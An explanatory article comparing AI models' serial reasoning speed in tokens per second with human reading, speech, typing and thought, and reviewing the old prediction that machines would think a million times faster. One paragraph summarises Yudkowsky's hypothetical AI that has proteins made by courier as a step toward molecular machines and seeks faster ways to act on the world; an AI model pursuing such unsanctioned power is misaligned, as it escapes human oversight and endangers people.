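# How fast AI systems think compared with human researchers

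## What serial thinking speed is and how it is measured

The serial thinking speed of an AI system is the number of reasoning steps that one running copy completes per second when each step needs the result of the one before. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, a step is writing one token (a short piece of text), so speed is usually measured in tokens per second. Serial speed matters for research because some reasoning has to happen in order. A mathematician, for example, cannot build on a lemma before finding out whether it holds. Running more copies of a model lets a laboratory follow more lines of thought at once, but it does not speed up a line of thought in which each step depends on the one before.

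### One question, from the prompt to the last token

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has to process a prompt before it can write anything. Epoch AI, a research institute, timed Astra on long prompts and fitted a curve to the results. The curve gives a wait of about 3.6 seconds before the first token when the prompt is 100,000 tokens of research notes with a hard question at the end.

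The model then writes reasoning tokens, text it produces for its own use before it answers, which takes far longer. In its *GPT-6 Astra* listing, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives an average wait of 200 seconds for the first token of the answer at the highest effort setting, and an output speed of about 45 tokens per second. At that speed, the model can write about 9,000 tokens in 200 seconds, nearly all of them reasoning. A 500-token answer takes another 11 seconds.

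These figures come from two different sets of tests, so the total of three and a half minutes is only a rough estimate. Even so, the model processes input much faster than it generates output. It takes under four seconds to process 100,000 tokens and more than three minutes to generate 10,000.

### Why token 500 has to wait for token 499

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The usual rule of thumb for English is that a token is three quarters of a word, so 45 tokens per second is about 34 words per second. Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with roughly 1,500 A4 pages, which is about 667 tokens, or 500 words, per page. The ratio of words to tokens is approximate because models split text differently, and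 two models with the same token rate can write different numbers of words per second.

To produce a token, the model makes a forward pass, a single run through all its layers of arithmetic. The pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from the text as it now stands. In symbols, the model treats the probability of a text of *n* tokens as a product:

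P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of token 500 is conditioned on token 499, so the model can't compute it until an earlier pass has produced token 499. Jin (2026) concludes in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that *n* tokens need *n* serial steps, however much parallel hardware is available. Engineers can have a program that uses less compute guess several tokens ahead and let the large model check the guesses together, but if the guess for token 499 is wrong, all the guesses after it must be discarded.

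All of a prompt's tokens exist from the start, so the model can process them in parallel. This phase is called prompt processing, or "prefill". In the next phase, decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time.

An experiment in *Write Back the Δ* (2026) shows roughly how much time a model saves by processing prompt tokens side by side. The researchers altered Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, so that each prompt token had to wait for the one before it. Prompts averaging about 1,100 tokens then took 35 seconds to process, about 510 times as long as with the ordinary method. That is 32 milliseconds per token, nearly the same as the 33 milliseconds the altered model needed to write one.

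The time for a whole request is therefore a sum of two terms that behave very differently, which *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) writes as

t_wall = t_prefill(N_in) + t_decode(N_out),

where N_in and N_out are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and in the output. In that study, of models that handle both images and text on small devices, one more output token cost at least ten times as much time as one more input token.

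Tokens are an imperfect measure of steps of thought, because a chain of 9,000 reasoning tokens may contain considerably less than 9,000 tokens' worth of reasoning that had to happen in sequence. Jin gives the example of a model that answers a geometry question by finding the coordinates of two points, recalling the distance formula, and putting the coordinates into the formula. The last step needs the results of the first two. But the first two don't depend on each other, so the model could have done them in either order or simultaneously. Ordinary decoding still generates them one after the other.

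### One reader's speed and the output of the whole system

Suppose a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds. A person watching the text appear gets 50 tokens per second. Companies seldom run a pass for one person, though; they group requests into a batch, and every request in the batch gets one new token from the same pass. With 64 requests in the batch the system produces 3,200 tokens per second, and each reader still gets 50. The 3,200 is throughput. The 50 is serial speed. (In practice a larger batch also makes each pass somewhat longer, so the individual reader often ends up with less.)

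*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) defines time per output token as the duration of decoding divided by the number of tokens in one output. It defines decode throughput as the number of tokens in one output times the batch size, divided by the same duration. Batch size appears only in the throughput formula, so a firm can greatly raise its throughput without speeding up any single chain of reasoning.

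According to its *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis reports a system's total output speed across all queries separately from the median speed of a single query. It keeps a fixed number of queries running for three minutes at a time, starting with one and raising the number until total output stops growing. An announcement that gives "tokens per second" without specifying which speed is meant can mislead readers by a factor as large as the number of queries running at once.

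Even for a single reader, the measured speed depends on when timing starts. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* used to measure output speed from the arrival of the first piece of text. Since 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has started timing when the request is sent, which includes the initial wait. If a model waits 2 seconds and then writes a token every 20 milliseconds, the old method gives 50 tokens per second for a 500-token reply and the new one gives about 42. For a 10,000-token reply, the new method gives 49.5 because the wait is a much smaller share of the total time.

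For example, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second under the old definition and 45 under the new one. This drop is not evidence that the model slowed down. It also can't all be attributed to the new definition, because the company changed its test prompts and its way of counting tokens on the same day.

### Time to first token

The initial wait is called time to first token, and only part of it is computation by the model. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft at the internet standards body IETF, defines it to include network transmission, authentication, admission to the service, time in the queue and prompt processing. Prompt processing takes up most of the wait on a quiet system with short prompts, but time in the queue may take up most of it on a busy system.

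Epoch AI tried to isolate the part of the delay before a model's first output that depends on prompt length. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 with prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Epoch filled the prompts with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and instructed the models to reply with the single word "OK". It switched reasoning off, sent the requests one at a time in shuffled order, and measured the time until the first piece of text arrived.

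The waits below are calculated from Epoch's fitted curves at two prompt lengths. The last two columns are Epoch's own figures for the extra wait per additional 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Wait at 100,000 tokens | Wait at 850,000 tokens | Extra wait per 10,000 tokens, at 100,000 | Extra wait per 10,000 tokens, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
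| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

With the GPT models, each additional block of prompt text adds more waiting time than the one before. With the Claude models, each block adds about the same amount. Epoch attributes the difference to attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. If every token attends to all earlier tokens, doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work, and Epoch infers that Anthropic's models do much less of this than OpenAI's. Epoch bases this inference on timings alone, and it considers the Opus measurements too noisy to establish whether the wait grows in a straight line. A wait that grows steadily can still be long, and Opus had the longest wait at both prompt lengths in the table. The pattern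 also varies within a model family. Epoch later found that GPT-6.1 Sol had a longer wait than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds against 1.3) but a shorter one at 850,000 (15.1 against 17.4).

Prompt length can also mislead, because services store the results of earlier processing. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long conversation may need less new processing than a shorter prompt with no stored results, if the results for the earlier part of the conversation are already stored.

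Time to first token is a good measure of how quickly a model can take in documents, but a poor measure of how fast it reasons. Epoch's curve for Astra implies that, at around 100,000 tokens of input, the model reads additional text at about 44,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousand times the rate at which it writes, and it reasons at the writing rate. For a model that reasons at length, time to first token may not show when the answer will begin, because the first token can be a reasoning token. Artificial Analysis therefore reports time to first answer token separately. For Astra, this ranges from 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting to 200 seconds at the highest.

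### Four things people call thinking speed

**Chip clock rate** is the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's operations, and for AI chips it is in the billions. It limits how quickly one elementary operation can follow another. It is a poor measure of thinking speed because each token takes so many operations. At 1.5 billion ticks per second, a 20-millisecond forward pass lasts 30 million ticks. Much of that time may not be spent on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides a forward pass into arithmetic, moving data out of memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays that occur however small the job is. A faster clock in the arithmetic units would leave the other three mostly unchanged.

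**Tokens per second**, for a single chain, is the closest thing to a direct measure of serial speed. It works well for comparing the same model on different hardware, but it doesn't measure how much each token accomplishes. According to Epoch AI, developers once thought 10 tokens per second was fast enough because that was about as fast as a user could read. That standard makes much less sense when a model, before answering, writes thousands of tokens that nobody reads.

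**Time to finish a task** matters to employers, and it can vary independently of token speed. On the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests of knowledge, coding and science, Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task at low effort and 19.2 at maximum, though its token rate only falls from 49 per second to 45. It takes longer at maximum effort because it writes about 52,000 tokens per task instead of 9,000, and its score is also higher, at 57 compared with 43. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra's successor did better on the company's internal test of long professional projects with 22% fewer output tokens, which would save time even if each token took as long as before.

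Task time is also the only one of these measures that allows a direct comparison with a person doing the same work. However, it applies only to the tasks measured, and published figures may leave out some of the time. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis divides the number of tokens a model used by the model's output speed, rather than timing the task directly, and that speed excludes the time outside tools take to run. If a model has to wait an hour for a simulation, the published figure could omit most of that hour.

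**Experienced time** is how long an interval feels to whoever is doing the thinking. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes 4.3 million tokens in a day, or about 6,500 A4 pages, which a person would need months to write. Saying that the model therefore experiences months in a day assumes that it has subjective experience and that each token corresponds to a fixed amount of felt time, and neither assumption can be tested by timing the model's output.

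## The prediction that machines would think a million times faster

Since at least the 1980s, writers on AI have predicted that machines would think about a million times faster than people. Most reached this figure by comparing the speed of electronic parts with the speed of neurons, so the prediction began as a claim about chip clock rates. Nearly all of these texts predate today's language models, and their authors had no general reasoning system to time.

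### Where the million came from

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, predicted that machines built with molecular precision would think more than a million times faster than people. He reasoned that their switches and signals would be that much faster than synapses and nerve impulses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, took up the idea in an essay of 1996. He imagined AIs doing the research that makes computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

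2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed would become infinite after four years, unless physical limits prevented it. This calculation holds only if research consists entirely of thinking. If each doubling also required three months to build new chips, the total time would grow without limit, so speed would never become infinite.

Ten years later, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) used a fixed millionfold speed-up. He describes an AI that designs proteins and has them made and delivered by courier, as a step towards building molecular machines. The delivery takes about a week, in which the AI gets about 19,000 years of thinking done. The speed-up doesn't apply to the courier, so Yudkowsky has the AI look for faster ways of acting on the world.

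In a 2008 blog post, *True Sources of Disagreement*, he reached the same number from the heat that neurons produce. He estimated that they give off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation, and concluded that it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without exotic kinds of computing. This argument is about physical limits, so it doesn't depend on how fast existing processors are.

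In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "speed superintelligence", which he defined as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He also compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times per second, with microprocessors, which run at about 2 billion cycles per second, a ratio of ten million.

The economist Robin Hanson expected much lower speeds in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of "ems", or human brains scanned and run as software. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson assumed that the cost of running an em would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so employers would choose how much speed to pay for. An employer could run a thousand ems at a thousand times human speed for about the price of one em at a million times human speed.

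Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Even allowing 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one neural spike, they concluded that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster.

### One tick for one neural step

All the versions based on neurons and transistors use the same formula:

speed-up = machine ticks per second ÷ (ticks needed per neural step × neural steps per second)

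The figure of a million comes from dividing a machine's billion ticks per second by a brain's thousand steps per second. This assumes that the machine completes one such step per tick, which usually goes unstated because it doesn't appear in the division.

The other inputs are hardly firmer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimates that an average human neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times per second. Depending on which rates an author picks, the same formula gives anything from ten thousand to a billion:

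| Neural steps per second | Machine ticks per second | Ticks per neural step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one step per millisecond) | 1 billion | 1 | 1 million |
| 200 (a high firing rate) | 2 billion | 1 | 10 million |
| 1 (a typical average rate) | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The average firing rate is the worst choice of the four. A neuron that fires once in several seconds can still respond within milliseconds when its inputs arrive, and this response time limits the speed of a chain of thought. That favours a figure near a thousand steps per second for the brain, and therefore the original estimate of a million-fold speedup, provided that one clock tick accomplishes as much as one neural step.

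A chip's arithmetic unit normally does less in one tick than a neuron does in one firing. A neuron combines inputs from about a thousand others, while the unit can handle only one input per tick, by multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A chip therefore needs either about a thousand ticks or about a thousand units working at once to do the neuron's work. Fetching the numbers also takes time. A reader of *True Sources of Disagreement* pointed out in 2008 that neurons keep their memory where they use it, while a processor can hold only a little data close by and has to fetch the rest from off the chip.

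Early brain simulations ran far slower than the clock-rate prediction. The blog post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* cites a simulation in which one of the largest computers in the world took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, which is 2,400 times slower than real time, even though its processors also ticked billions of times per second. The simulation was a scientific model of neurons that nobody had optimised for thinking, so it is weak evidence about the best that hardware could do. But it does show that a fast clock alone does not guarantee speed.

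### Erdil's objection

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), AI researcher Ege Erdil worked out how many clock ticks a language model needs. He based the calculation on Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip with a clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz. One tick lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds, which is too short for anything useful to finish. Reading from the chip's nearest cache (a small store of fast memory) takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350.

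Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock ticks, because of the combined delays of memory and of setting up each job. A multiplication big enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

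These multiplications also have to happen in order. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer, each of which needs the result of the one before:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That gives 50 tokens per second for a single chain of reasoning, however many users share the chip.

If one layer of the model counts as one neural step, then by Erdil's figures a step takes two multiplications, or about 282,000 ticks. The formula then gives a speed-up of 5 over a brain that takes a thousand steps per second, and 50 over one that takes a hundred. Layers and neural steps are not really equivalent, so neither result is a measurement, but the results show how much the predicted million-fold speed-up depended on assuming one tick per step.

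The 20 milliseconds per token can be shortened. Erdil used the 100-microsecond figure because companies want to keep expensive chips busy. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. A real model of that size would not reach this speed on one A100, since the calculation leaves out most of the time needed to move the model's data out of memory. Still, a large part of the gap between 50 and 1,100 tokens per second is economic, since an operator can give up some efficiency to get more speed.

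### Do machines think faster "in any meaningful sense"?

Erdil then claimed, more boldly, that the models of the time did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, similar to Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. One forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations. By these figures, a brain has enough capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

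This calculation doesn't support the claim. By the same division, an H100 should also produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. It might do so across many users, but Erdil had just explained why a single user gets about 50. If capacity doesn't determine a chip's serial speed, there is no reason to think it determines a brain's, and nobody observably produces a thousand tokens of thought per second.

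Several readers replied that 50 tokens per second was already fast. One calculated that this is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. The same reader admitted that models at the time could produce little except routine code at that rate. Erdil accepted that the models were ahead in raw output, estimating about 20 words per second for a model and one for a person typing quickly. (50 tokens is closer to 37 words.) He contrasted this modest lead with arithmetic, where computers are ahead of people by a factor of ten billion or more.

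In the exchange that followed, Erdil narrowed his claim. He agreed that AIs could think faster than people but said they didn't yet do so once quality was taken into account. He also argued that serial speed tends to fall as systems become more general. A language model, for example, does many tasks but is much slower than a calculator, which does one narrow task. GPT-4 took longer per token than the less capable GPT-3.5, but Erdil thought it was fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task.

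Another reader proposed a simpler rule, which compares two systems' times only on problems that both can solve, preferably the hardest of those. If one system can't solve a problem at all, it is neither faster nor slower than the other. The reader judged that, by this rule, the language models of the time were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil objected that the rule also makes a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. It does, but only for arithmetic, where that seems right. The rule can also be applied with a stopwatch, whereas adjusting speed for quality requires deciding how much speed a given gain in quality is worth, which Erdil didn't specify.

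His point about generality looks weaker in 2026 if it is about time per token. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, yet its 45 tokens per second are close to the 50 that Erdil derived for the A100. Better chips since then may have offset a slowdown. The tradeoff between capability and speed is easier to see in whole answers, which take Astra much longer at high effort because it writes more tokens.

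### The case for dedicated hardware

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models gave the most detailed reply. General-purpose chips reuse a limited number of arithmetic units. The engineer imagined a machine with a separate unit for every connection in the network, as in a brain, so that it could compute a whole layer within a few clock cycles.

By the engineer's count, the H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 such units. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion connections, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. It would run at the H100's clock speed of 1.755 gigahertz, roughly a million times faster than a brain running at 1 or 2 kilohertz.

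Erdil objected that signals need time to cross that much silicon, even at the speed of light, and that a model can't do all its operations in one tick, because later layers need the results of earlier ones. The engineer answered that the machine would consist of many smaller chips with optical links. He added that brains also work through their layers in order, so a machine that ran each layer a million times faster would still be a million times faster overall.

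The engineer's own figures fall short of a million-fold speed-up. A person takes about 300 milliseconds to react, which the engineer modelled as 187 layers of neurons plus delays in the nerves. Each layer of the machine would need about ten clock ticks, or 1,870 ticks in total. To react a million times faster than the person, the machine would need a clock of 6.25 gigahertz. At the H100's clock speed, it would take just over a microsecond, which is about 280,000 times faster than the person. Any delay between chips beyond what the ten ticks allow would reduce the speed-up further.

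The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon and electricity earn much more in slower systems that share hardware among many users. Hanson's prediction that ems would run a thousand times faster than humans rests on a similar view, that people buy speed only when it is worth the price.

### Possible machines and actual machines

The old prediction combined a claim about what hardware could do with a claim about how fast AI systems would be once they existed. Yudkowsky's heat argument is only about hardware. The courier story also depends on the second claim, because it requires an AI that runs a million times faster than a person.

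The hardware claim is still open. Sandberg (2018) reviewed how much faster computation could become and concluded that processing speed was far from its physical limits, although communication had already reached them. Erdil's argument doesn't contradict this, since he was describing how existing chips run existing models.

But a millionfold speed-up would take a very different kind of machine. A million times the speed of a fast typist is a million words per second, or about 1.3 million tokens. Each forward pass would have to finish in 0.75 microseconds, which leaves 3.75 nanoseconds for each of Erdil's 200 multiplications, or about five of the A100's clock cycles. The A100 needs about 30 cycles just to read from its nearest cache, and its minimum time for a multiplication is 1,200 times too long. A machine that fast would need to keep its data beside its arithmetic units, perform far fewer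 steps in sequence, or both.

The prediction of a millionfold speedup has so far been wrong about actual systems. Astra writes 34 words per second, which is 34 times the speed of Erdil's typist but only about 1/30,000 of the predicted speed. Some services run other models considerably faster on special chips, but none comes close to a million words per second. Erdil's claim that machines don't think faster in any meaningful sense has also proved wrong, at least for writing text that both people and machines can produce. The size of the machines' lead in thinking itself depends on how fast people think, and typing speed is a poor measure of that.

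## Human reading, speaking and reasoning speed in tokens

Psychologists have measured how fast people read, speak and type, but nobody has measured how fast they think in tokens per second. If a token is three quarters of a word, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second. By this conversion, people type about one token per second and read about five. Estimates of thinking speed vary far more, from about one token per second to nearly 90.

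### Reading, speech and typing

The best figure for reading comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, or 5.3 tokens per second, and most read between 175 and 300. The paper included only studies in which healthy adults read ordinary text in their native language for comprehension or for fun. The participants were mostly university students, who may read faster than other people. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 words per minute and other adults 218.

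Textbooks had long put reading speed at 300 words per minute. Part of the evidence for that number was a table of ten skilled readers, and Brysbaert found that they were probably all MIT undergraduates.

Reading speed also depends on the purpose. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put it at 138 words per minute for memorising a text, 200 for learning from it, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning for a word. For a scientist working through a difficult paper, the 200 for learning (4.4 tokens per second) is probably more realistic than the average of 238. *Does reading speed matter?* cites a laboratory maximum of about 800 words per minute with comprehension (18 tokens per second), reached by showing words one after another in the same place so that readers didn't have to move their eyes.

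Speech is slower than silent reading. Narrators read audiobooks at 140 to 180 words per minute, and other estimates of speaking rates are similar. A round figure of 150 gives 3.3 tokens per second. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, several studies have found that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute, which is close to the speed of silent reading. This suggests that reading and listening share a limit of five or six tokens per second on how quickly people take in language, and that conversation is slower because speakers can't articulate words that fast.

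*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) tested 168,960 volunteers, who each copied 15 sentences. They averaged 52 words per minute, or 1.2 tokens per second, and the fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words per minute. Most were teenagers and young adults who had come to a commercial website to test their typing. They read and memorised each sentence before typing it, so the test measured how fast their fingers moved, excluding the time it takes to think of something to write. Typing researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as a word, so the rate in ordinary English words is somewhat lower. Allowing for that, the average typist produces about one token per second.

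### Inner speech

Mouths and fingers limit how fast people can speak and type, so inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, might be a better measure of how fast they think. But two studies give enormously different estimates of its speed.

Korba (1990), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded their speech muscle activity. They then reported the abbreviated inner speech they had used and expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. Korba divided the length of these expanded statements by the solution time and got the equivalent of more than 4,000 words per minute. That is 89 tokens per second, twice the speed at which GPT-6 Astra writes.

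Korba's figure of 4,000 words a minute reflects how long it takes to explain a thought more than how many words the thought contained. Nobody in the experiment spoke that fast, even silently. Someone can notice in a second that two words rhyme and then use fifty words to explain how, but the explanation comes afterwards and may include reasoning that never took place.

In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind in complete sentences, both silently and aloud. Inner speech was slightly faster than speech aloud, presumably because it doesn't require moving the lips and tongue. This puts inner speech in full sentences a little above 3.3 tokens per second. However, the participants timed themselves, and Netsell and colleagues said the method still needed checking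 against physical measurements. Inner speech in fragments is probably faster, but neither study establishes by how much.

### Ten bits per second

Human speed can also be measured in bits of information instead of words. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question if both answers are equally likely. They illustrate this with the game Twenty Questions. A guesser who usually wins with 20 well-chosen questions has picked out one thing from about a million (2²⁰), which takes about 20 bits. The other player took a few seconds to think of that thing, so they were thinking at 10 bits per second or less.

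The general formula is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for someone who makes no mistakes. The task determines which differences between actions count. When a typist copies a manuscript, it matters which key she presses, but not whether she holds it for 91 or 92 milliseconds.

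An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A letter chosen at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter in English text carries only about one, because the preceding text usually makes it much easier to predict. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when they copy random characters.

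Tasks that need little movement give similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It could have been in any of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the rate was 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at 4.9 bits per second. These are records, so most people would be slower.

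The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates accurate only to within a factor of two, and their list goes up to 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that there is a bottleneck but puts it at less than 50 bits per second. He writes for Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so benefits if people can use a fast connection. Still, his limit fits Zheng and Meister's list, and he and they differ by at most a factor of five.

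A more common objection is that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister agree that it takes in far more. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but only a tiny part of this affects what a person does. Most people feel that they see a whole scene in detail, yet they can describe very little of it with their eyes closed. Zheng and Meister argue that little of the rest is stored unconsciously, citing an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where lines covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, and learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

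That answer is reasonable for how much people learn from their senses, but it doesn't address how much work the brain does with what it already knows, which matters more for thinking speed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the quantity behind the 10 bits as the rate at which a person forms and selects distinctions that matter to a task and turns them into behaviour. The rate therefore measures the choices but not the effort behind them. Choosing among 32 equally likely chess moves is worth 5 bits whether the player takes one second or ten minutes. A ten-minute move would therefore count as 0.008 bits per second, however much analysis went into it.

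### Converting bits into tokens

Converting 10 bits per second to tokens requires an assumption about how many bits a token carries. Zheng and Meister use five characters per word and one bit per character, so a token of three quarters of a word carries 3.75 bits, and 10 bits per second is 2.7 tokens per second. This is the typist's 120 words per minute in different units, so the conversion adds no new evidence about thought.

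Other assumptions give lower rates:

- *The transmission sense of information* (2008) uses 4.5 letters per word and 1.3 bits per letter, which comes to 4.4 bits per token and 2.3 tokens per second.
- *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. At 1.5 bits and five letters per word, a token carries 5.6 bits, and the rate is 1.8 tokens per second.
- The blog post *Ultra Instinct* assumes 10 bits per token, so a person gets one token per second. This would be right for tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024 with equal probability. Real vocabularies are much larger, but English is so predictable that an average token carries a good deal less than 10 bits.

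About two or three tokens per second is therefore the better conversion for ordinary English.

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) estimated how fast speech conveys information. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They counted syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, and multiplied this rate by the average information per syllable, calculated from written texts. Syllables carry between 4.8 bits (Basque) and 8.0 bits (Vietnamese) on average, but speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to talk more slowly, so the languages cluster around an average of 39 bits per second.

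Dividing 39 bits per second by 3.75 bits per token gives 10.4 tokens per second, about three times as fast as people talk. The result is too high because the two figures were calculated differently. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it in the same word, while the estimate of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses much more of the preceding text. Using less context makes each piece of text appear to carry more information, so a token would also carry more than 3.75 bits by the method used for the syllables. Counting words is a safer way to estimate the speed of speech in tokens.

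### How much faster models are

Some forecasters assume that people think at about 10 words per second. The table compares this assumed rate and the rates above with Astra's 45 tokens per second and another model's 70.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Astra's speed-up | Speed-up at 70 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 39 | 61 |
| 10 bits per second, at 3.75 bits per token | 120 | 2.7 | 17 | 26 |
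| Speech | 150 | 3.3 | 14 | 21 |
| Silent reading | 238 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 13 |
| Thought, as some forecasters assume | 600 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Inner speech, expanded afterwards (Korba) | 4,000 | 89 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The model that writes 70 tokens per second is about 60 times faster than a typist, but only about 5 times faster than a person who thinks at 10 words per second. The ratio depends far more on the choice of human rate than on the choice between these two models. The rate of 10 words per second doesn't come from any of the measurements above. It is two and a half times the average reading speed, which allows generously for thought that runs faster than language. Korba's figure would make people faster than both models, which is another reason not to treat it as a rate of thought.

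The reading row compares a person reading text with a model writing it. If both are reading, Astra is roughly 8,000 times as fast, since it processes prompt text at 44,000 tokens per second. The table's figure of 13 is useful only if reading speed is a fair stand-in for the fastest rate at which people can think in words.

### What working hours add

A model that runs all 168 hours of the week gains another factor of 5.6 over someone who does six hours of intensive work on five days, or 30 hours in total.

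One estimate from an online forum combines this factor with token speed and concludes that 240 tokens per second amounts to a 1,000-fold speed-up:

240 tokens per second × 0.75 words per token = 180 words per second

180 × 5.6 = 1,008

The model is 1,000 times faster than a person only if the person produces one word per second, or 60 words per minute, which is a little above the average typing speed. The same model is about 400 times faster than speech and about 250 times faster than silent reading. If human thought runs at 10 words per second, the speed-up is about 100, and reaching 1,000 would take roughly 2,400 tokens per second.

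The factor of 5.6 also applies only to work that takes a person many days. If a researcher can finish something in an afternoon, the model gains nothing from being able to work through the night. For longer projects the factor could be smaller, because people sometimes solve problems outside working hours and a model may have to wait for an experiment or instructions. With a 40-hour week, it is 4.2 even before such delays. It makes sense to keep this factor separate from serial speed, since it makes a project finish sooner without making any step of the reasoning faster.

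### Why no single rate is right

All the rates in words per minute treat thinking as a stream of language, but people differ in how much they think in words. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that adults' experience of inner speech varies "from near constant to nonexistent". They compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but about as well at switching between tasks. People can evidently do at least some kinds of thinking without silently talking to themselves, and a count of inner words would miss that thinking. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) discusses thoughts that come without words or images, which psychologists call "unsymbolized thinking".

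Others have claimed that inner speech hardly ever stops. Loevenbruck (2018) quotes the psychologist Bernard Baars, who wrote that it "goes on all the time", and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said that people can't go a minute without talking to themselves. Loevenbruck considers such positions extreme. Even if Baars and Chomsky were right about most people, constant inner speech wouldn't show that all thinking happens in words, since other mental work could go on alongside it.

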